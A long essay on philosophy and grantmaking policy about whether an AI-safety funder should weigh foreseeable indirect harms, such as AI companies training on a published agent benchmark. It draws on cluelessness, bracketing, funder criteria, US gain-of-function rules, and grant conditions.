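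A body that stays out of AI to avoid causing harm faces the same problem with anything else it funds. If it pays for a children's hospital, the children saved there will grow up, drive, have children and change who else is born, so the hospital also has enormous effects that nobody can foresee. A rule against causing any indirect harm would therefore stop the body from funding anything. If the body may instead disregard harm it cannot predict, it has to ask which AI projects do predictable harm rather than reject the whole field.

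### Ways out of paralysis

Some philosophers have suggested that you do not count as doing harm when it results from another person's voluntary act. This would excuse the trip to the supermarket, since the deaths result from other people's driving. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader. A dictator wants to buy weapons and will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, the dictator will buy from someone less scrupulous. Most people think the trader should still refuse, which is hard to explain if the murders are entirely the dictator's doing.

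A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that we might blame the arms trader but would never think of blaming every supply chain that made some murder possible. That seems right, partly because the trader knows what his customer will do, while a steel company whose metal ends up in a rifle usually does not. An evaluator of the agent test is closer to the trader in this respect, although the AI companies' plans are nothing like the dictator's and the evaluator's complicity would be far smaller.

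Another way to avoid the problem is to say that an act is acceptable if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. The trip for milk is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, and you benefit from getting the milk. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with it, but they think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

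Their verdict here is less obvious than their verdict on the arms trader. People accept vaccines that very occasionally kill someone who would have stayed healthy, because the vaccine improves everyone's chances before anyone knows who will be harmed. If this justification works, it also permits the agent test, provided that everyone's chances are better with the test than without it. The evaluator would have to estimate whether they are, which requires considering how AI companies would use the tasks.

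MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a third answer. Foreseeable benefits look small under the premises because they are usually short-term. If you are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely, the good you hope to do may be as large as the unforeseeable harm. But your whole life must then serve this aim, because going out for milk is still forbidden unless it helps. This answer would be especially unwelcome to a funder who wanted to stay out of AI, because it would forbid an ordinary grant to a concert hall but might permit grants to prevent an AI catastrophe, if they had a good enough chance of working.

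### Whether refusing is neutral

The paralysis argument depends on the claim that sitting still merely allows things to happen, and the case for staying out depends on the same claim about refusing to fund. Jonathan Bennett described a case where sitting still does more than that. An earthquake throws you on top of someone, and she will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there until she dies, you have not merely allowed her death. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they cannot say exactly what makes this one different, and they are "not totally confident" that their argument supports keeping still.

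Refusing a grant is usually more like allowing harm than doing it. When the body turns down a first-time applicant, it leaves them in the same position as before. But if the body has supplied most of a non-profit's budget for three years and encouraged it to hire staff, then stops funding it without notice in the middle of a project, the body has helped to create the situation that its refusal makes dangerous. The doctrine of doing and allowing gives much less support to a refusal like that.

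Even an ordinary refusal can have foreseeable victims. If AI agents become able to do AI research and no public test shows it, officials may act months later than they could have, and people may die as a result. These people can't be identified in advance, but neither can the victims of faster AI development. A body that refuses the agent test should expect some chance of each kind of harm and compare them. Under the doctrine, it may give less weight to harm it would only allow, but it may not ignore that harm.

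The harm that a refusal allows is easier to forget than the harm a funded project causes, because critics can trace the latter to an identifiable project. An evaluator who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse more often than one who wants to avoid harm.

Leaving the field would also do less than it seems to help a grant-recommendation body avoid foreseeable harm, because the funder can keep giving money to AI projects with less advice. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had declined to consider AI in 2025, Tallinn would still have been interested in the subject and might have funded much the same projects after fewer people had looked for problems. If the body moved on to other fields, its grants could still affect AI. The backers of a scholarship for gifted mathematicians will probably never check how many capabilities researchers it produces, though it may produce as many as an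 AI safety fellowship does.

A better reason for staying out is incompetence. The trustees of a small local charity may know a lot about nearby schools and nothing about machine learning. If they cannot tell a useful AI project from a harmful one, they should leave AI to others and fund what they understand. This reason applies less easily to a body that recruits evaluators for their knowledge of AI. Wei Dai, who turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic, knows the field well and still doubts that he can identify good AI projects with confidence. But specialists who cannot tell whether a grant would do more good than harm also cannot tell whether refusing it would be better.

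### The case for ignoring what nobody can know

A body that stays in the field could still ignore indirect effects, on the grounds that nobody can know them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel, whose predecessor told him he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. If the story is true, a brave and kind act contributed to millions of deaths. But it would be ridiculous to tell a child to consider that possibility before rescuing someone.

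In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued from this kind of ignorance that consequentialists can almost never tell which act is best. They believe the best act is the one with the best consequences, so they have to count every consequence for as long as the world lasts, and nearly all of those are hidden from us. Lenman thought people should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee, and concentrate on living decently among the people and projects around them. An evaluator following this advice might check that the agent test's tasks are realistic and its staff honest, without considering how the test could affect the fate of civilisation.

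Lenman's advice covers only unforeseeable effects, so it does not cover what AI companies will do with the test, which a conscientious evaluator could foresee quite easily. MacAskill and Mogensen also doubt that anyone can say which effects are unforeseeable. If an effect is foreseeable only when it is certain to happen, then reckless driving is acceptable, since most reckless drivers get home without hurting anyone. If an effect is foreseeable when its probability is above some fixed level, then you may press a button that has slightly less than that chance of killing one person, in return for some modest benefit. But if you learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you obviously need to think again. A body that disregarded every effect below a fixed probability might overlook extinction, the harm it was set up to prevent.

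Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees with Lenman that we cannot know which act will actually turn out best. Nor can we hope that the good and bad surprises will cancel out. Suppose you toss a coin 10,000 times, winning a dollar for each head and losing a dollar for each tail. The average distance from zero after n tosses is about

√(2n/π)

which for 10,000 tosses is roughly $80, and it keeps growing as you play. But before you start, you have no reason to expect a gain rather than a loss, so the game should not affect your plans. Greaves thinks the same is true of most remote effects. For every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These effects may be huge, but they make no difference to the *expected* value of helping her.

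This reasoning depends on a *principle of indifference*, under which you treat two possibilities as equally likely if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Stated so broadly, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you cannot see, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that the book is red, because the book is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, the probability becomes one tenth. Greaves replies that the principle can fail for books and still work where the possibilities mirror each other exactly, as the two stories about the old woman do. Elinor Mason argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can prove the principle independently, but that all practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

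### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old woman's case *simple cluelessness* and does not think it should worry us. She is more concerned about *complex cluelessness*, where we have specific reasons to expect one option to have better remote effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may bring more inventions or more environmental damage. These possibilities are not symmetrical, so we cannot simply assume they are equally likely.

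*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks. The distinction is still useful for sorting the effects of a grant. If the non-profit publishes the agent test on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday, different children will eventually be born, but an evaluator can safely ignore that effect. An alarming score on the test is harder to deal with, because it might lead governments to regulate AI or to build it before a rival does, and there are good reasons, of different kinds, to expect either.

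Mogensen extends the idea of complex cluelessness. He suggests that when the evidence is this poor, a reasonable person's beliefs are better represented by the set of all probabilities the evidence leaves open than by a single probability. That person can then use the *maximality rule*, which permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

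Suppose the agent test's warning is worth 40, and there is a chance p that the test will bring dangerous AI forward, at a cost of 100. The expected value of the test is

40 − 100p

If the evidence allows any p from 0.2 to 0.6, the test's expected value runs from 20 down to −20, while refusing is worth 0. The test is better than refusing at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the rule permits the evaluator to do either.

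Mogensen uses the rule to conclude that a person who cares only about doing the most good does not have to prefer donating to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The first can save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the second spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. But the long-term effects of each donation matter far more than its immediate effects, since even a tiny change in the risk of extinction would outweigh the difference between a life and a wish. Nobody knows which donation has the better long-term effects.

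Mogensen doubts that projects to reduce the danger from AI would do any better, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and none is likely to arrive soon. He admits that he relies on intuition to judge how widely the probabilities should be spread, and that he cannot show the maximality rule to be correct. He is even inclined to believe that the usual recommendations are right, but does not know how to defend them.

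If Mogensen is right, an evaluator who considers every effect may have no guidance about whether to fund the agent test. His argument doesn't support staying out, because it makes funding just as permissible as refusing. Nor is it a reason to ignore the indirect effects, which produced the uncertainty. If she fell back on a short list of fixed criteria, she would still need some reason to think that projects that meet them do good.

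### Bracketing

A recent proposal comes closer to justifying a policy of ignoring indirect effects. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from the common feeling that uncertain effects in the distant future should not stop anyone from saving a child today. They suggest *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest.

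The example is again the choice between mosquito nets and wishes. One child may catch malaria, another would like a wish, and the choice also affects the people of the future. They count as −100 in the calculation if the world runs out of resources and as 50 if it does not. The chance that resources run out is 30% if you pay for the wish, but could be anywhere from 20% to 80% if you pay for the nets.

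| Who is affected | Value of paying for nets | Value of paying for a wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who would like a wish | 0 | 1 |
| People of the future | −70 to 20 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 30 | 6 |

You cannot tell from the totals which donation is better, because the nets might be worth much more than 6 or much less. The difficulty comes entirely from future people. If you set them aside, you are comparing 10 with 1, and the nets are clearly better. Kollin and colleagues use a range of 30% to 80% for the nets, but with that range the nets are never better for future people than the wish and are usually worse, so by their own definition you would not be clueless about the future. Starting the range at 20% fixes the example.

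One of the method's two versions, *bottom-up* bracketing, considers one person at a time and drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. It can choose a project that is certain to do much less good. Suppose project A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Bea or Carl, but you have no idea which. Project B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bea and Carl project A would leave out. Project B is certain to do more good, with a total of 20 against 11. But you can't tell which project is better for Bea or which is better for Carl, so bottom-up bracketing drops them both, considers only Ann and chooses A.

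*Top-down* bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here it is clear for all three together, so B wins. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version, but it has problems. Sometimes two of the largest groups favour different options, and the method gives no answer. It can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison sets different people aside. Someone who followed such a ranking might pay a little for each swap until she was back where she started with less money. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for whole sequences of choices that prevents this, though they are not sure it is the best one. Future people are also hard to identify when every option leads to different births, so they suggest using regions of space and time instead of people.

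Other philosophers and forum writers are still arguing about the method. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000 on the Effective Altruism Forum for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of the problem. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) took up the version that Kollin and colleagues had rejected, and shared second place among the ordinary prizes. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition attracted 76 essays but that the judges did not award the large prize. The judges were Mogensen and two of the four people who proposed bracketing.

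A body could not use bracketing to ignore only the harm from the agent test. If its evaluators are clueless about whether the test will make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, bracketing requires them to set aside everyone whom such a catastrophe would affect. This removes both the companies' contribution to the danger and the value of the warning from the calculation. The only remaining benefits are some paid work for researchers and a little time saved at AI companies, and the money would do far more good if spent on mosquito nets.

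Kollin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Bracketing cluelessness*, arguing that efforts to prevent catastrophes can easily backfire and that bracketing favours work with clear benefits in the near future. In a forum discussion of the proposal, one commenter expected that work on AI risk would struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects once the far future was set aside. For a body like SFF, then, bracketing is mostly an argument to stop funding AI work.

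The evaluators might avoid that conclusion if, like Tallinn, they expect dangerous AI within a few years. Most of the people at risk would then be alive today, and the evidence about what will happen to them may be good enough to support a judgement. But bracketing would then keep the predictable harm in the calculation along with the predictable benefit, because it sets effects aside when they are unclear, regardless of whether they come about through other people's choices.

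### What an evaluator can predict

Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think one option makes it more likely than another, even if it is unlikely either way. By that standard, it is easy to foresee that AI companies will train on the agent test, since there is no equally plausible story in which companies train on the tasks because the non-profit never wrote them.

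The training may make powerful AI arrive sooner, and an evaluator can't dismiss that prediction just because nobody knows whether the effect will be good or bad a thousand years from now. The same uncertainty applies to the effect of a warning. The non-profit wants to give a warning because it thinks people need time to prepare for dangerous AI. If they do, taking some of that time away is a harm. An evaluator who doubts that time to prepare is valuable has no reason to count the harm, but she also has no reason to fund the test.

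She can often compare the two effects without knowing anything about the distant future. Suppose the test would alert officials to the danger three months earlier. If the companies' training also made the dangerous agents arrive one month sooner, officials would gain two months to prepare. If the agents arrived four months sooner, officials would lose a month. Both figures would be hard to estimate, but they depend on how known organisations behave over the next year or two.

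Ignoring the companies can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong version of a project. Suppose keeping half the tasks secret would lower the value of the warning from 40 to 35 but halve the chance that the test made dangerous AI arrive sooner. The expected value would then be 35 − 50p.

| Option | Expected value if p = 0.2 | Expected value if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the grant | 0 | 0 |
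| Publish every task | 20 | −20 |
| Keep half the tasks secret | 25 | 5 |

With these invented numbers, the half-secret test is better than both other options at every probability the evidence allows. The maximality rule, which did not settle the choice between refusing and publishing everything, now requires the evaluator to recommend the half-secret version. She doesn't need to decide whether p is closer to 0.2 or 0.6. If she leaves out what the companies will do, she compares only 40 with 35 and recommends publishing every task.

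## Can fixed criteria and grant conditions settle what to fund?

Predicting what AI companies will do with a project takes time, and an evaluator must repeat it for every application. A body might prefer to do the thinking once, write down the conditions a project must meet, and fund whatever meets them.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because anyone with a speedometer can tell who broke it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because somebody has to judge what was reasonable. A narrow criterion, such as "The applicant is a registered charity", works like a rule. "The project will not speed up AI much" works like a standard, because an evaluator who applies it honestly still has to make all the predictions that fixed criteria were meant to make unnecessary.

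### The case for narrow criteria

Narrow criteria are quick to apply. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) comes fairly close to using them in its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, and officials aim to check it and finish their background screening within three working days. Full applications then receive marks for feasibility, impact, governance and value for money. A proposal needs at least four out of five on every criterion to reach the investment committee, which makes the final decision. The marks require some judgement, but far less than an open question about whether the world would be better off. By comparison, a main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months.

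Fixed criteria also let applicants predict the result. If a non-profit knew that a body never funded tests whose tasks were all public, it could keep half of its tasks secret from the start, or not apply. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have a much harder time doing this. SFF tells them that the outcome of each round varies with who reviews it, and it gives no feedback to those it turns down. It encourages them to try again, partly because different people will probably read the application next time. SFF is honest about this, but two identical projects can get different answers, which is hard to call fair.

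Fixed criteria are also harder to bend under pressure. People who work on AI safety often know each other, so evaluators may have to judge the projects of friends or former colleagues. A rule requiring evaluators to leave such decisions to others would have applied to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, whether or not anyone thought personal ties had affected the foundation's judgement. Others can see when an evaluator breaks that rule, but they have nothing to check when an evaluator simply calls a friend's project "acceptably risky".

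Rules are especially useful when each exception looks reasonable on its own. A rule against investing in companies that build advanced AI would have stopped Jaan Tallinn from investing in Anthropic without anyone having to refute his reasons, but it would have stopped him even if he was right.

### What the criteria leave out

A project can meet every criterion on a list and still do harm that the list doesn't cover. Suppose a body requires a registered charity, competent staff, a realistic budget, a plausible account of how the work reduces danger, and open publication. The agent test would pass easily, though its main danger comes from AI companies training on its tasks, which none of these criteria address. Requiring open publication even increases that danger. Epoch AI would probably have met the same criteria in 2022, since it collected data and published forecasts.

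The body could add a ban on projects whose results would help companies train more capable models. This would rule out the agent test, but it would threaten most of the careful work that measures what AI can do, including much of METR's. It might also rule out the version of the test with half the tasks secret, which did better than refusal at every probability in the earlier example. A ban on projects whose *purpose* is to make AI more capable would let the agent test through however much the companies gained from it, because the non-profit's purpose is to warn officials.

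Applicants also learn to write for the criteria. If a funder says it gives marks for a clear account of impact, it will receive many of them, including some from applicants whose proposals have little else to recommend them. AI companies similarly optimise for public tests. Applicants with experience of writing proposals have an advantage, so criteria that look fair can still favour insiders.

How a funder combines its marks also matters. DSIT requires at least four on each criterion, so a proposal with marks of 4, 4, 4 and 4 goes forward, but one with 5, 5, 5 and 3 does not, even though the second proposal's total is two points higher. This rule is sensible if each criterion covers a separate failure that no other strength could make up for, such as fraud. It makes less sense for a project like the agent test, where a very valuable warning might justify a moderate risk.

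Criteria also go out of date. A funder who wrote a list in early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, might have thought of very few of the dangers that now worry evaluators. The body can revise its list, but somebody then has to keep predicting how new kinds of project could do harm.

### How funders word their rules

Several funders have published criteria relevant to a project like the agent test. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) comes closest to banning acceleration. It tries to reject grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks", especially work that may bring "significantly faster AI progress" or that "can easily contribute" to making dangerous AI look safe. These are standards rather than fixed rules, because applying "sufficiently" or "significantly" requires estimating the grant's effect.

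The agent test might well satisfy the ARM Fund's wording on faster progress, since an evaluator could reasonably think that a few dozen tasks would make no significant difference to an industry this size. The wording on false reassurance is more of a problem, because a company could easily quote a low score to show that its agents were harmless, and "easily" does not require the harm to be large. One fund manager would write an assessment and score the project, and the others could read the application and add their own scores. The fund approves a project if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3 out of 5. The managers thus weigh the danger together with the benefits, so the fund's screen is a way of taking responsibility for indirect effects rather than an alternative to it.

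Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took a different approach in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance. It named model evaluations among the subjects it wanted to fund, so the agent test was eligible. Applicants had to identify the most important ways their projects could fail or do harm, and show that they could tell serious risks from minor ones, but projects did not have to be free of risk. Applicants usually know their projects best, but they also have the strongest motive to play down the danger. A non-profit might even gain credit for writing well about the risk of companies training on its tasks, and still publish every task as planned. The foundation used the short first application mainly to assess strategy, track record and judgement, and looked harder at risks only in the full application.

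That call closed on 25 January 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the foundation wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. Its AI fund still supports technical safety research, governance and training, and through Project Tailwind it now seeks founders for new institutions. Coefficient Giving has published a list of projects it would like them to start, but expects the best founders to have strong ideas of their own. The agent test could fit the fund's subjects, but whether it was funded would depend on the staff's judgment.

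Some exclusions have nothing to do with harm. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for work on health and prosperity, excludes projects that are mainly about catastrophic risks from AI because a different fund handles them. The agent test would be rejected there even if it were safe. A long list of exclusions may therefore show only how a foundation divides its work among departments.

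Subject limits would also decide the matter in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026. The foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expected to give about $10 million to projects on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore could help make AI safer, although the United States and China dominate its development. They suggest several roles for such countries, including independent evaluation. A charity in Singapore that offered the agent test as part of a plan to make the country a trusted evaluator might fit the call well, but a charity in California that offered the same tasks without such a plan probably would not. AI companies could train on the tasks just as easily in both cases.

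Two funders concerned with safety can disagree widely about what to support. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on new technologies, has a call for AI safety projects that seeks open-source AI agents to automate key parts of scientific research, including designing and running experiments. The ARM Fund might reject such an agent because it could speed up AI research. By the institute's standards, the agent test would seem to carry little risk, since it would only measure what agents can do. In *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call, the institute warns that a few organisations are gaining control of computing power, talent and decisions, and proposes a decentralised network in response. Someone who fears concentrated power more than speed will want quite different criteria from someone with the opposite priority, so a body cannot write its criteria until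 it has decided what the danger is.

SFF's fixed rules about who may apply concern legal status and country, not harm. For example, it recommends no grants to non-profits in countries that the United States has declared foreign adversaries. Beyond that, it relies on its evaluators, who can consider anything they think relevant, including a change to the project that no list would have suggested. But they don't have to consider what AI companies would do with the agent test, so in practice SFF's treatment of indirect effects depends on what that year's evaluators think about them.

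### The American rules on dangerous biology

Governments that pay for biological research have faced this problem for longer than funders of AI safety. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious may learn how to prepare for an epidemic, but it may also cause one by accident or show someone else how to cause one. The United States has had funding policies for such research since 2012 and has replaced or added to them several times. The current one is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026.

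The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent such as a virus more dangerous. The ban covers research that aims at any of the following outcomes, achieves one, or carries a substantial risk of one:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
2. weakening people's immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
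3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that had died out.

To be banned, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. A harmless change to a harmless microbe is therefore not banned, even if the change is on the list.

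Research that might lead to one of these outcomes but is not clearly banned needs a review. The researcher first judges her own proposal and attests to her answer in writing. If she thinks it may be covered, she and a committee at her institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent body for the whole government then advises the agency, within 90 days if it can.

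The plan must change the experiment so that the work stays outside the ban. Researchers cannot use the plan to justify doing banned work carefully. After funding begins, the committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and may be barred from getting more for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals in which researchers declared that there was nothing to review.

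An AI funder could copy this design by listing outcomes such as "making AI agents better at AI research". The agent test might well contribute to that outcome without aiming at it, so it would go to reviewers, who could ask the non-profit to keep some tasks secret before it received any money. The body would use the list to identify which applications need careful thought, not to settle what to fund, and evaluators could skim the others with less fear of missing something. Listing outcomes also works better than listing subjects. A list of risky subjects might include "AI evaluation" and catch hundreds of harmless projects, but miss a mathematics scholarship whose graduates mostly go to AI companies.

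The American definition of potential danger would need changing for AI. It covers outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are possible but highly unlikely. A funder worried about human extinction cannot ignore an outcome just because it is unlikely, since it may be bad enough to outweigh its low probability.

It is too early to know how well the 2026 version works, but its introduction has already shown the danger of halting work before replacement rules are ready. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work in May 2025, according to its *Implementation Update*. The White House had promised new rules within a few months, but the American magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any. The rules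 came in July 2026. Even then, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous had to stay paused until the review body existed and the agencies had issued their guidance, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The deadlines for those steps fell in October and November 2026.

The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that about 40 projects were in this position. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government had in effect introduced the list before the review, so researchers had no way to show that a project was harmless. A grant-recommendation body would do the same to its applicants if it froze every AI project on a list while it looked for reviewers.

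People also disagree about how clear the rules are. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health department's preparedness agency, promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Both views are understandable, because the seven outcomes are fairly clear but somebody still has to judge whether the consequences would be "significant", and most of the difficult cases will depend on that judgement.

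Refusal has drawbacks here too. Specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. The policy partly allows for this, since it calls for weighing the possible contribution to new medicines against the danger.

The rules have two gaps that matter for AI. First, they do not ban purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government has promised only to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Yet the agent test, like most AI safety work, consists entirely of software and information.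 Second, the ban covers only federally funded research, and the government would need a new law to stop all such research funded by private donors. A private funder's ban is weaker still, since a rejected applicant can ask another funder.

### Conditions between yes and no

An evaluator who likes the agent test but doesn't want it published in full would rather fund a safer version than reject it. The obvious way to get one is to put a condition on the grant.

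The simplest condition restricts what the grantee may spend the money on. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, so it had no such restriction. In its later call for AI governance work, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for particular projects. It expected organisations that received general support to continue with work much like their past successes.

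Restrictions are weaker than they look, because a grantee can move its other money. Suppose a non-profit has $500,000 of its own and plans to spend $300,000 on the agent test and $200,000 on a course for officials. A funder who dislikes the test gives $200,000 for the course alone. The non-profit pays for the course with the grant and moves its own $200,000 to the test, which now has $500,000. The grantee has kept its promise, but all the extra money has gone to the project the funder disliked. If the funder had given $350,000 for the course, the course would have gained at least $150,000, but the test could still have gained $200,000. The restriction works much better if the grantee has no other money.

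Paying a grant in stages gives the funder a chance to stop. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to start a new grantee with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it had more evidence of success. But a funder who looks only for success at renewal may not notice harm. The stages also have to match when the danger arises. The agent test does little harm while the non-profit is writing tasks and trying them out on human researchers. Once it publishes them, companies can copy them and nobody can take them back. The funder must therefore decide whether to continue just before publication, whatever the accounting year. SFF's Speculation Grants work almost the other way round, because they come before the main evaluation.

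Funders already make some payments depend on later events. Part of what SFF recommended for METR depends on METR raising money elsewhere, and SFF could also recommend a payment that depends on a safe publication plan. But a grantee paid in stages cannot easily hire good people, because the later money may never come. A funder who stops halfway may also leave an unfinished project to less responsible people.

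The funder can also refuse to release any money until the applicant has a plan for possible harms. The American biology rules include this requirement. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, applied it to AI researchers, who had to plan for the harms their projects might do to society before they could receive funding. For the agent test, such a plan would at least make the non-profit write down who else would want the tasks. But a plan written to obtain money may offer only a few paragraphs of reassurance, so the funder needs someone who can judge whether it is adequate. The grantee may also forget the plan once the money arrives.

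Review before publication deals more directly with the agent test's main danger. The non-profit could publish the scores and a few sample tasks, keep the other tasks secret, and release old ones once agents can do them all. The dispute over FrontierMath, which was secret from the public but not from OpenAI, shows why the condition should state who may see the tasks and require the non-profit to disclose any payment from an AI company.

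The reviewer should be independent of the funder. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, so few people would trust a test of Anthropic's agents if either of them could hold back the results. The reviewer could be limited to removing dangerous detail, with a deadline after which the non-profit was free to publish. The funder would then be unable to block scores that embarrassed a company.

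The Survival and Flourishing Fund's existing conditions generally favour openness. It asks grantees to publish openly by default, and it warns companies outside the four countries where it usually funds companies that it will probably require stricter commitments to open-source development or other legal restrictions. The fund says these requirements are meant to satisfy American charity law. They help show that the money serves the public, but for the agent test they would also help companies train on the tasks, so a condition that prevents one kind of abuse can easily make another kind of harm more likely.

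### Following up

A condition does little good if nobody checks whether the grantee keeps it. SFF does not generally track its grantees, and it tells applicants that it needs no reports from them after it makes a recommendation. The organisation that pays the grant may set its own requirements. This is a reasonable division of paperwork, since the payer has to account for the money. But a payer can confirm that the non-profit spent its grant on the agent test without learning whether three AI companies have trained on the tasks.

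SFF's position is easier to defend for a body that judges only the project in front of it. A body that accepts responsibility for foreseeable consequences also has to find out whether it foresaw them correctly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that companies will train on the tasks within a year. One result can't show whether her estimate was accurate, but the results of fifty such predictions would show whether she was usually too hopeful. If nobody collects the results, she can't learn from them, and neither can the evaluators who join the following year. The problem is more serious for SFF because its record depends on a few large successes, which it may never hear about.

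Follow-up can also limit harm that has already begun. If the non-profit learned that companies were training on its public tasks, it could replace the tasks and warn officials not to trust the latest scores, but someone has to notice the training first. A body that decides not to look has a poor excuse if it later says it did not know. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning an awkward fact as if they had known it. Nothing suggests that SFF avoids follow-up for that reason, but it still learns just as little as if it did.

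The body could do most of the checking itself by reading what the grantee published, looking for mentions of the test in AI companies' reports on new models, and talking to a few people who had used it. This would take up less of small charities' time than requiring reports, and it would rely less on grantees, who have an incentive to describe their own work favourably. It may still be impossible to tell whether a company trained on a particular set of tasks, let alone whether powerful AI arrived sooner as a result. If a round produced 150 grants and each took one day to check, one person could do the work in less than a year. One per cent of SFF's main round of 2026 would be about $636,000, enough to employ several people.

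The body would not need to check every grant equally closely. Under the American biology rules, committees review each year the projects that needed a risk plan before funding. If SFF did the same, it would recheck the agent test but not most of its other grants.

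## How can the expected harm of a grant be weighed against its benefit?

Fixed criteria can identify the applications that need careful thought, but an evaluator must still weigh the harm of each against its benefit. For the agent test, she must decide whether the warning it provides is worth more than the help it gives AI companies, and she needs a common unit to compare them. One convenient unit is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "microdoom". The post's model, which carries a disclaimer that it is "extremely naive", estimates that one extra person working on AI safety averts 49 microdooms.

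### Building the calculation

The evaluator can start from a simple formula:

net value = benefit − (chance of acceleration × days gained by developers × risk added per day lost)

The benefit is how much the grant lowers the risk of catastrophe, and everything in the brackets is the expected harm. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent test produces an alarming result that officials would not otherwise have seen. If it does, there is a 1% chance that they respond with a measure that matters, and such a measure would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 in a million. The benefit is

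0.1 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 2 in a million

For the harm, suppose there is a 10% chance that the published tasks bring powerful AI forward, that they bring it forward by half a day, and that each lost day adds 10 in a million to the risk. The expected harm is

0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 in a million

and the net value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in a million. The 10% is not the chance that companies train on the tasks, which they almost certainly will. It is the chance that the training makes a noticeable difference to when powerful AI arrives.

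The evaluator can then work out how wrong each estimate would have to be, with the others held fixed, before the grant did more harm than good.

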